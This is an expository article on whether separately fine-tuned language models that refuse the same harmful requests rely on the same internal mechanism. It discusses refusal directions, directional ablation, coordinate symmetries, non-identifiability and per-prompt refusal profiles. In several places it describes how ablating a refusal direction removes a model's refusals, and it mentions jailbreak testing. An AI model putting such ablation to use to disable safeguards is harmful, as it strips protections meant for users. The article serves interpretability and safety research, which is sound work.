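# Whether fine-tuning runs that refuse alike share the same internal mechanism

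## Refusal training and the question of a shared mechanism

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline certain requests, such as requests for help making explosives. Developers first pretrain a base model on a large body of text. They then put it through post-training, which takes much less compute and teaches it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside neural networks, try to explain refusal by comparing a model's internals before and after post-training. They usually examine only one trained model, which leaves open whether their explanation also describes a second model that learned to refuse the same requests in a separate training run.

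The question arises with OLMo 2 1B, a small open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute published a base model, a version trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate example answers, and a version trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches from pairs of better and worse answers. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) tested all three on 60 harmful prompts. The base model refused few, while the SFT and DPO versions refused nearly all. Labunets then estimated a single direction of internal activity associated with refusal in each version, removed it, and counted refusals again. Removal had a much smaller effect on the SFT version than on the DPO version, although their directions were almost the same.

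In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found a starker contrast between two larger models built on Llama-3.1-8B, an SFT model from the open Tülu 3 project and Meta's own Instruct model. On 100 harmful prompts, the SFT model refused 99% of the time and the Instruct model 98%. After Du and colleagues removed each model's own refusal direction, the SFT model still refused 79% of the time and the Instruct model 1%. Removing the SFT model's direction had a larger effect on the Instruct model, lowering its refusal rate to 36%. The SFT model may have other routes to refusal, or the search may have picked a poor direction for it. Either way, the direction found for each model accounts for refusal well in the Instruct model and badly in the SFT model, and this difference can't be seen in their refusal rates before removal.

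The differences in these two comparisons cannot be attributed to the training method alone. Labunets points out that the OLMo versions differ in their data and training history as well as their objective. The two Llama models come from different developers, who used different training recipes. A cleaner test would compare runs that differ in only one known respect.

### The parts of a transformer

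A transformer, the architecture behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. That vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, in two steps:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

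Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters layer $l$. The attention step has several heads, which bring in information from the same and earlier positions. The MLP block is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

In OLMo 2 1B, the vector has 2,048 entries and passes through 16 layers. Researchers studying refusal usually read it at the fixed tokens between the user's request and the model's reply, where the model has processed the whole request but has not started its answer.

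### What the training losses leave open

SFT on refusals uses prompts paired with example answers. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the training set, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for its example answer, which has $|y|$ tokens. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the training set. The term $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer's $t$-th token after the prompt and the preceding tokens. If the example answer opens with "I" and the model gives that token a probability of 0.01, the token contributes about 4.6 to the loss; at 0.9 it contributes about 0.1.

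Refusals are normally a small part of a broad mix of training data. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) removed the safety examples from their SFT data. The 8B model's average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed about the same.

DPO works on preference pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build its loss from the shift in an answer's log-probability relative to a reference model:

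$$\Delta_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss compares this shift for the two answers in a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\big(\Delta_\theta(x,y_w)-\Delta_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big)\Big]$$

For a harmful prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ would typically be a refusal and the rejected answer $y_l$ a compliant reply. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is frozen and is normally a copy of the SFT model from which DPO starts. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference model.

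At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so both shifts are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)\approx 0.69$. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the refusal by 2 and lowers that of the compliant answer by 3. With $\beta=0.1$, the number inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1\times(2+3)=0.5$ and the loss drops to about 0.47. The pair's gradient also shrinks, because it is scaled by $\sigma(-0.5)\approx0.38$, down from 0.5. DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

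The SFT and DPO losses depend only on the probabilities of answers, not on the attention heads, layers or directions that produce them. Two sets of weights that assign the same probabilities to the training answers therefore have the same loss, even if their internal mechanisms differ. In practice, the starting weights and the path training takes from them narrow down which set of weights a run reaches.

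Chance affects the path a training run takes. Training processes examples in small batches, and a random shuffle decides which examples share a batch and which come last. Post-training starts from the base model's existing weights, so there may be nothing else to randomize. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), the post-training seed sets only the order of the examples. Other runs add new weights, which may also need random starting values. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices alongside them. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed sets both the initial random values of one such matrix and the data order. Some developers also use dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Even with every seed fixed, a rerun can diverge from the original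 because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding errors.

Randomness in the SFT run affects the DPO run that follows, because DPO starts from the SFT model and also uses it as the reference model. In Tülu 3, the preference data also include answers sampled from the SFT model, so a different SFT run would have led to different DPO data.

Released models have also been selected from several runs. Lambert and colleagues ran SFT with five seeds at 8B parameters and three at 70B, and released the run with the best average benchmark score at each size. The averages ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 at 8B and from 70.0 to 72.6 at 70B. The Tülu model that kept refusing in the comparison by Du and colleagues was therefore the top scorer of five, and we can't tell from that comparison how the other four would have responded.

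Similar refusal rates are weak evidence that models share an internal mechanism. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) followed six branches of one pretraining run that differed only in their final stretch of pretraining data. After identical SFT, the branches refused at nearly the same rates, but they then diverged under an identical DPO recipe. The branches must therefore have already differed in some way that their refusal rates did not reflect.

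### The refusal direction and its ablation

Much of the evidence on refusal rests on a measurement from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran a model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, recorded the residual stream at layer $l$ and position $i$, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}}x_i^{(l)}(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}}x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

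In this formula $t$ stands for a whole instruction, and $|\mathcal{D}|$ for the number of instructions in a set. The result is the refusal direction. To learn whether behaviour depends on it, the experimenter scales it to length 1, written $\hat r$, and subtracts from each activation the part that lies along it:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top}x)$$

Arditi and colleagues apply this procedure, called directional ablation, at every layer and token position so that no later component can read or restore the direction. A large drop in refusals then indicates that the model's refusals depend on that direction.

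Suppose a residual stream has only two entries, and two harmful prompts give the activations (5, 4) and (3, 6), while two harmless prompts give (2, 0) and (0, 2). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so the refusal direction is their difference, $r=(3,4)$. Its length is 5, so $\hat r=(0.6,0.8)$. The harmful activation (5, 4) has a component of $0.6\times5+0.8\times4=6.2$ along this direction. Ablation subtracts $6.2\times(0.6,0.8)=(3.72,4.96)$ and leaves (1.28, −0.96). The harmless activation (2, 0) has a component of 1.2, and ablation also leaves it at (1.28, −0.96), so a later layer can't distinguish these two prompts.

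The match is exact only because each harmful point in the example equals a harmless point plus $r$. Real activations also differ along many other directions, which later layers may use. So only an experiment can determine whether ablation stops a model from refusing, and the Tülu model shows that it may not.

### One direction in each of thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues ran this experiment on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate direction at every layer and at every token position after the instruction. They kept the candidate that did best on another 32 of each. Ablating it had to reduce refusals, adding it had to produce them, and the model's other behaviour had to change little. The unmodified models refused nearly all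 of 100 new harmful instructions, and ablating the direction lowered their refusal rates. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga.

The paper offers this only as an existence proof. In their earlier forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), the researchers left open what the directions represent. They may represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing a person could name. Later work such as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single direction does not fully explain refusal.

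Even if we accept the result in full, it shows only that each model examined has some direction on which refusal depends. That direction could differ between models, including between two training runs of one model. The search ran separately for each model, with its own choice of layer and position, and the study did not include two training runs of the same recipe on the same base model.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose a second run has its harmful average at (5, −2) and its harmless average at (1, 1). Its refusal direction is (4, −3), which is perpendicular to the first run's direction, (3, 4). Ablating (3, 4) from the second model therefore leaves the difference between its averages unchanged. Both runs could refuse the same prompts, each through a single direction, and separate studies of them would report the same main result, but the direction from one run would not explain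 refusal in the other.

There are decent reasons to expect more agreement than this. Two runs from one base model start with the same weights, and *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) notes that studies of fine-tuning mostly find it reusing the base model's existing circuitry. But refusal may not simply be inherited from the base model. Du and colleagues found that the direction for judging statements true or false barely changed between the base Llama model and its two post-trained versions. The base model's refusal direction, however, had little similarity to theirs, and ablating the base model's direction left the SFT model refusing 99% of harmful prompts and the Instruct model 95%. If post-training builds a new refusal mechanism, separate runs could build different ones.

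### What a mechanistic diff claims

Model diffing is the comparison of two models' internals. Dumas (2025), in the AI Alignment Forum reference entry *Model Diffing*, defines it as the study of mechanistic changes introduced during fine-tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as a search for differences in features, which are properties that a model represents internally, or circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out a computation.

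Here, a mechanistic diff is an account of which internal changes between two versions of a model cause a change in behaviour. A list of differences is not enough, since training changes a great deal that has no bearing on refusal. An experimenter can test a proposed cause by removing it, as ablation does, or by building it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses the second method on reasoning models, building the proposed difference from interpretable parts and measuring how much of the fine-tuned model's performance it recovers.

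A sound comparison of one base model with one post-trained model supports a claim only about that post-trained checkpoint (one saved set of weights). For example, it might show that the OLMo DPO model's refusals depend on a particular direction at layer 7. More prompts, better controls and a second way of judging refusals would all strengthen this claim, but they wouldn't extend it to other checkpoints, because every measurement comes from the same weights.

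If we claim that training OLMo 2 1B on this SFT data and then this DPO data makes refusal depend on that direction, we are making a claim about the runs the recipe would produce. Testing a thousand prompts on one checkpoint still gives a sample of one run, so more evidence requires training again with a new seed or data order and repeating the analysis. This is uncommon. According to *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on training dynamics, most circuit analysis covers a single model and often a single checkpoint. Chang and colleagues describe the same problem in safety benchmarking, where researchers test jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a refusal) on one checkpoint and treat the result as a property of its data and training.

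Claims about refusal training in general also cover other base models, other example refusals and other training methods. They can fail even where a recipe gives the same mechanism every time. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports that the choice of training method changes how refusal is computed on the same base model. The thirteen chat models studied by Arditi and colleagues are more relevant to these general claims than to claims about a single recipe. They cover many developers' choices, so the next chat model will probably also have some direction of this kind. But each model comes from a single run, so we can't separate what its recipe reliably produces from what was particular to that run.

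## Deciding what counts as the same mechanism

Before comparing two runs, an experimenter has to decide how similar their internals must be to count as the same mechanism. The strictest standard requires post-training to have changed the same weights by the same amounts. The loosest requires only that both models follow the same algorithm, which even models of different sizes can do. Two runs can meet one standard and fail another, so anyone who claims they share a mechanism needs to say which standard they used.

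The table below lists five standards, from strict to loose. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

| Standard | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Same weight change | Subtracting the base model's weights from each post-trained model gives the same result | The results differ |
| Same direction in the same coordinates | The refusal directions have a cosine near 1, and ablating either one has the same effect in both models | The cosine is low, or an ablation works in one model and fails in the other |
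| Same direction after a change of coordinates | A rotation fitted on text unrelated to refusal carries one direction onto the other, and ablating the rotated direction works | The rotation aligns other activations well but not the refusal directions |
| Same components | Refusal depends on the same attention heads and MLP blocks in both models | One model needs a component that the other can lose |
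| Same algorithm | Both models compute the same intermediate steps, and altering a step changes both models' answers as the algorithm predicts | Altering a step has the predicted effect in only one model |

Two models fine-tuned from the same base with identical weight changes are the same model. Almost any change of seed makes the weight changes differ, even if only in weights that don't affect refusal, so we learn very little from a mismatch. Testing for identical weight changes is mainly useful for checking that a rerun reproduced the original exactly.

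Comparing directions in the same coordinates is more informative, but cosine similarity should be paired with an ablation test. For example, the OLMo versions that Labunets compared have almost the same direction but differ in how much refusal depends on it.

### Two identical models with perpendicular refusal directions

A low cosine can also mislead, because very different weights can compute exactly the same function. The simplest case is the order of the neurons in an MLP block. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, write the block as $W_2\,\phi(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$, where $\phi$ acts on each neuron separately. A permutation matrix $P$ reorders the neurons:

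$$W_1' = PW_1,\qquad b_1' = Pb_1,\qquad W_2' = W_2P^{\top}$$

Reordering a block's neurons doesn't change its output, because each neuron keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. The refusal direction also stays the same, since it is in the residual stream. But a comparison that matches neuron 512 in the original model with neuron 512 in the reordered copy would show a difference.

Rotating the residual stream has the opposite effect, leaving the neurons and heads in place and moving every direction. Let $Q$ be a rotation matrix, so that $Q^{\top}Q=I$, and replace each residual vector $x$ with $Qx$. To compensate, every matrix that reads the stream gets a factor of $Q^{\top}$ on its right, and every matrix that writes to it gets a factor of $Q$ on its left:

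$$W_{\text{read}}' = W_{\text{read}}Q^{\top},\qquad W_{\text{write}}' = QW_{\text{write}}$$

A reading matrix then computes $W_{\text{read}}Q^{\top}Qx=W_{\text{read}}x$, so the head or MLP block that uses it produces the same output $u$ as before. This output is added to the stream as $Qu$, and the new sum $Qx+Qu=Q(x+u)$ is the old sum, rotated. The last matrix, which turns the stream into token probabilities, also undoes the rotation. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two networks are equivalent if the model normalizes its vectors with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length, since a rotation does not change lengths. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which a rotation can change, but the paper shows how to rewrite such a model with RMSNorm without changing its output.

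We can apply this to the earlier two-dimensional example, where the refusal direction was (3, 4). Suppose a later layer triggers a refusal when an activation's component along (0.6, 0.8) is above 4. The harmful activation (5, 4) has a component of 6.2, so the model refuses, and the harmless activation (2, 0) has a component of 1.2, so it answers.

Now build a second model by giving the whole stream a quarter turn, which sends each vector $(a,b)$ to $(b,-a)$. The two activations become (4, −5) and (0, −2). The later layer now reads along (0.8, −0.6), and the scores are still 6.2 and 1.2. The second model therefore answers and refuses exactly as the first does. Its harmful average, however, has moved from (4, 5) to (5, −4) and its harmless average from (1, 1) to (1, −1), so its refusal direction is (4, −3). The cosine between the two refusal directions is

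$$\frac{3\times4+4\times(-3)}{5\times5}=0$$

Ablating the first model's direction in the second model also fails. Removing (3, 4) from the second model leaves its score for the harmful prompt at 6.2. Applying the quarter turn to (3, 4) gives (4, −3), and removing that direction brings the score to 0, as removing (3, 4) does in the first model. In a real residual stream with thousands of entries, almost any random rotation would prevent transfer in a similar way, because a direction and its rotated copy would be nearly perpendicular. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between them is typically within a few hundredths of 0.

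These symmetries account for much of the apparent distance between real models. After correcting for them, Theus and colleagues interpolated linearly between the weights of two independently trained GPT-2 models with little or no rise in loss.

Allowing a change of coordinates can produce false matches, because any direction can be rotated onto any other of the same length. An experimenter who fits the rotation to the refusal directions will always find a match. A match is evidence of a shared mechanism only if the experimenter fits the rotation to other data, such as activations on ordinary text.

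### How a shared base model anchors the coordinates

The problem is much smaller for a same-base pair, meaning two models post-trained from one base model with different seeds. Both runs start with the same neurons in the same order and the same axes in the residual stream. To rotate the stream, post-training would have to make coordinated changes to every matrix that reads or writes it. The loss is the same for a model and its rotated copy, so its gradient has no component along the rotation. Some rotation could still occur, because training takes finite steps and common optimizers such as Adam scale the step for each weight separately, but a large rotation would be surprising.

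Some evidence suggests that the axes stay fixed. Du and colleagues found that the direction for judging statements true or false was almost unchanged after post-training, and a general rotation would have moved it. The large change they saw in the refusal direction is therefore probably real. Before comparing refusal directions in any two models with the same base, an experimenter can make a similar check by comparing their activations on harmless text, without any fitting.

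A same-data pair lacks this anchor because its two base models were pretrained separately on the same data, starting from different initial weights. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) identifies different initializations as a source of misaligned coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) fits rotations between models trained from different seeds and reports that directions tied to shared input and output weights stay fixed while directions inside the middle layers rotate. We should therefore expect a cosine near 0 between the raw refusal directions of a same-data pair, even if the mechanism is the same.

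### Comparing components and algorithms

Attention heads and MLP blocks remain identifiable when the residual stream rotates, so comparing components avoids the problem of rotation. Researchers usually call the resulting set of components a circuit, which can also include the connections between them.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that different circuits were weak evidence of different mechanisms, because a circuit search had picked out different parts of the same mechanism. The researchers gave five Pythia models a simple copying task and varied only how common the copied tokens were in the pretraining data. The search produced 75 circuits that looked specialized for rare or common tokens, but connections found with one group of tokens also worked for the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the groups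 recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

To check that the tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one that required copying from the prompt and another that required recalling a memorized answer. Ablations in six of these models confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the same tests then found differences in both structure and function.

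Comparing lists of components can also make different mechanisms look the same. Two models could use the same head for different purposes, for example to detect harm in one and to choose the opening words of a refusal in the other.

The loosest standard concerns what the components compute. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two algorithmic explanations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To test for equivalence without having to write the algorithm down, they create variants of each model by altering components that don't matter for the task. They then measure whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. The score is near 0 if they consistently do and near 1 if they resemble both about equally.

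Sun and Toneva tried the test on transformers that they had built by hand to check whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. The score averaged 0.43 among four algorithms based on sorting, but 0.01 between those and two based on counting. They then tested models on completing a sentence with the right name, a task for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. These results are promising, but neither experiment involved refusal, and most of the models differed by more than their random seed.

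The "same algorithm" standard can also be too easy to satisfy. Sun and Toneva point out that it excludes nothing if an experimenter may use any mapping, however complicated, between a model's activations and an algorithm's steps. The mapping has to be simple, and the experimenter should choose its form before seeing the results. The description of the algorithm also has to be specific, because "detect harm, then refuse" fits almost any model that refuses harmful requests.

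### Many explanations of one small network

So far we have assumed that each model has one mechanism for the experimenter to find and compare. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested that assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They applied two common strategies:

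- **Circuit first.** Find a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour alone, then work out which logical operation each neuron performs.
- **Algorithm first.** Write down a way of computing XOR, then look for neurons that match its steps when the experimenter swaps in values from other inputs.

Neither strategy gave a unique answer at either stage. The network contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average. When the search started from algorithms instead, both of those tested fitted the network perfectly, and those two alone could be matched to different parts of it in 159 ways. This is non-identifiability, in which the evidence fits more than one mechanism and gives no basis for choosing between them.

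As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

The counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. In another network, whose valid formulas Méloux and colleagues list in full, two formulas use the same neurons and differ only in whether one neuron stands for "both inputs are 1" or its negation. XOR also has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise), so there is very little evidence to rule out explanations. When the researchers trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations per operation fell as they added operations, up to about four. A language model performs far more tasks but is also vastly larger, so we can't infer from these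 small networks how many explanations of refusal to expect.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a similar pattern in small pretrained language models. The models answered questions that require an intermediate fact. For example, naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands requires knowing that the country is France. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the intermediate fact, which usually made the model give that fact as its answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. For some of the questions where replacing all 12 activations worked, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the model's preferred answer. This happened for 3 of 10 such questions with Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 with Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 with Gemma-3-1B.

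### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a related argument about directions. A steering vector $v$ is a direction that an experimenter adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Like the refusal direction, it often comes from subtracting one average activation from another. Their argument runs as follows:

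1. For a small steering strength $\alpha$, the model's output scores change almost linearly, so $o(x,v)\approx o_0(x)+\alpha J(x)v$. The matrix $J(x)$, the Jacobian, records how each output score responds to each entry of the activation on prompt $x$.
2. Suppose some nonzero vector $v_0$ has no effect on the output, so that $J(x)v_0=0$. Such vectors make up the null space of $J(x)$.
3. Then $J(x)(v+v_0)=J(x)v$, so $v$ and $v+v_0$ steer the model identically.
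4. Any multiple of $v_0$ works equally well, so infinitely many different directions have the same effect, and behaviour under steering cannot single out one of them.

For example, if the output depends on only the first two entries of a three-entry steering vector, steering with (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 5) gives the same result, although their cosine similarity is only about 0.71.

The algebra is sound, but it needs a null space that all prompts share. A language model has many more output scores than activation entries, so its Jacobian could have no null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the null space is large in practice because activations from 200 prompts varied along only 57 to 139 directions, out of 4,096 in one model and 2,048 in the other. This shows where activations tend to lie, but not which directions affect the output, and they acknowledge that they did not verify the link.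 The sample also limits the result, because 200 prompts can span at most 200 directions if they took one activation per prompt, as their definitions imply.

They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. None of the traits involved refusal. For each trait, they steered with $v$ and with $v$ plus a random perpendicular vector, then scored the generated text with a classifier. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 they treat as negligible.

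Whether this is informative depends on how large the random vectors were relative to $v$. They had length 1, but the paper does not give the length of $v$. If $v$ had length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would turn it by less than 6 degrees, and we would expect two nearly identical vectors to produce similar text.

A second test used perturbations as long as $v$ and measured the change in the output scores for the next token. A vector in the null space would cause no change. The perturbations changed the scores by 54% to 84% as much as steering did in Llama, and by 85% to 105% as much in Qwen. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that the perturbations changed the scores less than replacing $v$ with a random vector of the same length did, with ratios of 0.47 to 0.73. But replacing $v$ removes its effect and adds the random vector's. If the two effects are equally large and unrelated,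 the total change is $\sqrt2$ times either one, which gives a ratio of about 0.71 even with no null space, and four of the five Qwen ratios are between 0.71 and 0.73.

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that such changes are diffuse and do not push the trait in any consistent direction. They may be right, but then the claim is only that two vectors get similar scores from a classifier, which is weaker than claiming that the vectors have the same effect on the model.

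It is also unclear how well either vector steered. The researchers plot trait scores at several steering strengths but don't tabulate how far steering moved them from their unsteered level. Two vectors that both fail to change a trait will look equivalent. This matters most for their most striking example, a pair of sentiment vectors for Llama that had a cosine of −0.54 but produced text that differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The vectors point in largely opposite directions, but they could easily give that result if neither had much effect on sentiment. In a further test of truthfulness and agreeableness, differences between $v$ and its perturbed version reached about 0.7 standard deviations. The researchers attribute this to noisier classifier scores, but a wider spread of scores would by itself make the standardized difference smaller.

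The argument is a good reason not to call a direction unique just because it steers well. The experiments do not show how many equivalent directions a real model has, and they did not test refusal.

### Several explanations or several mechanisms

Non-identifiability concerns how many explanations fit one model, whereas the question about training runs is whether two models work differently. Neither implies the other.

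Two researchers could study identical copies of the XOR network and give conflicting explanations, because each could report a different one of its 85 circuits. The same could happen with refusal if the search for a direction had several good candidates and small differences in the prompts determined which one it returned.

Real differences can also exist where each model has only one explanation. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their seed. All six were at least 98.9% accurate on the name-completion task. The researchers looked for the smallest set of attention heads whose outputs, when swapped in from another prompt, switched the model's answer more than 90% of the time. A search over all 144 heads found exactly one pair that met this threshold in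 each of the five models and none in GPT-2 small, which needed three heads. The ambiguity found by Méloux and colleagues cannot explain this difference, but the difference does depend on the threshold. At 95%, some of the five models needed two heads and others needed three.

He and colleagues also tested refusal in five chat models. They confirmed statistically that each model has at least one direction whose removal stops the model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. Like the earlier result from Arditi and colleagues, this doesn't rule out a model having several such directions.

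The usual reply to non-identifiability is that more evidence narrows down the candidate mechanisms. In an example from He and colleagues, two small networks give the same outputs for the same inputs but have different internal wiring. Recording only the outputs can't distinguish them, however many trials are run, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

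A second kind of intervention can also help. In the example above, steering could not separate (3, 4, 0) from (3, 4, 5), but ablation can. Take the harmful activation (5, 4, 0), which scores 6.2 along (0.6, 0.8, 0). Removing the direction (3, 4, 0) reduces the score to 0, while removing (3, 4, 5) only halves it, to 3.1. Yavuz found a real case in 12 neurons of Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to help the model name capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect, so there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

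New prompts and measurements at several layers add constraints. A vector with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another, because the Jacobian changes with the prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept this in principle but expect the shared null space to remain, because they think it depends mainly on the model's weights. They did not measure it directly. Extra evidence also has limits. The algorithm-first search by Méloux and colleagues used interventions on every input and still found many matches.

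Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what a network will do and allows someone to control it. Experimenters can apply the same standard when comparing runs. They can ablate the direction found in each run in the other run's model, rather than just comparing the two directions. If ablating either direction suppresses refusal in both models, a low cosine between them may only mean that each model has more than one usable direction. If each direction works only in its own model, and the models' coordinates match on ordinary text, the two runs probably do refuse in different ways.

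## Checking that two runs refuse alike

A difference between two runs' mechanisms is surprising only if the runs behave the same way, and equal average refusal rates are weak evidence that they do. The table below shows two invented models that each refuse five of ten prompts (R marks a refusal and A an answer).

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
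| Model A | R | R | R | R | R | A | A | A | A | A |
| Model B | A | A | A | R | R | R | R | R | A | A |

Models A and B each refuse half of the ten prompts, but they treat only four prompts the same way. Two models that refused at random at that rate would agree on about five. We would learn little from finding different mechanisms in A and B, because they must differ internally in some way to treat six prompts differently.

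Real models can also refuse at similar average rates but refuse different prompts. Chang and colleagues post-trained twelve models from three pretraining runs on the same data, then tested them on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. As scored by an automatic judge, each model failed to refuse between 46% and 51% of the prompts. But the prompts they failed to refuse differed noticeably between pretraining runs.

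A better comparison uses each model's refusal profile, which is its refusal or non-refusal rate on every prompt in a fixed set. The comparison has four steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts that includes plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests.
2. Sample many responses to each prompt from both models, with the same settings.
3. Label each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and check some of the labels by hand.
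4. Compare the average rates for each kind of prompt, then correlate the two profiles and correct the result for sampling noise.

The last step needs both measurements because a correlation ignores the overall refusal rate. Suppose one model refuses three prompts 10%, 30% and 50% of the time, and another refuses them 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. Their profiles have a correlation of 1, although the second model refuses each prompt 20 percentage points more often. Matching the average rates isn't enough either, because checkpoints from two runs can have the same average but different profiles.

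### Sampling each prompt repeatedly

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its predicted probability, so the same model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this happens. Four open models (7 to 12 billion parameters) each answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. Temperature sets how random the choice of tokens is, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable one. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts had responses with different labels.

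This measure makes the models look less stable than they usually are, since one odd label in 20 responses is enough for a prompt to count as mixed. Many of the changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of prompts with mixed labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The instability was also concentrated in certain topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of copyright requests had fewer than 16 of 20 responses with the same label, while none of the self-harm requests did.

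One response per prompt is still too few to compare two runs. At temperature 1, the label of one response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of five responses on 90.3% of prompts. Two copies of the same model, each tested once per prompt, would therefore appear to disagree on some prompts.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve the problem. Larsen still found mixed labels on 5% to 12% of prompts, partly because rounding errors on graphics processors changed the responses and partly because the judge was inconsistent. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the judge gave mixed labels on 9 of the 154 prompts where all five responses were identical. A temperature of 0 also hides how close a model is to answering. Two models that refuse a prompt 95% and 55% of the time at temperature 1 may both refuse it at temperature 0.

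Chang and colleagues sampled 20 responses per prompt at temperature 1. That is enough to compare whole profiles, but the refusal rate measured on any one prompt is noisy. If two identical models each refuse a prompt half the time, their measured rates will differ by 30 points or more about one time in twelve. Among a thousand such prompts, around 80 would show a difference that large by chance.

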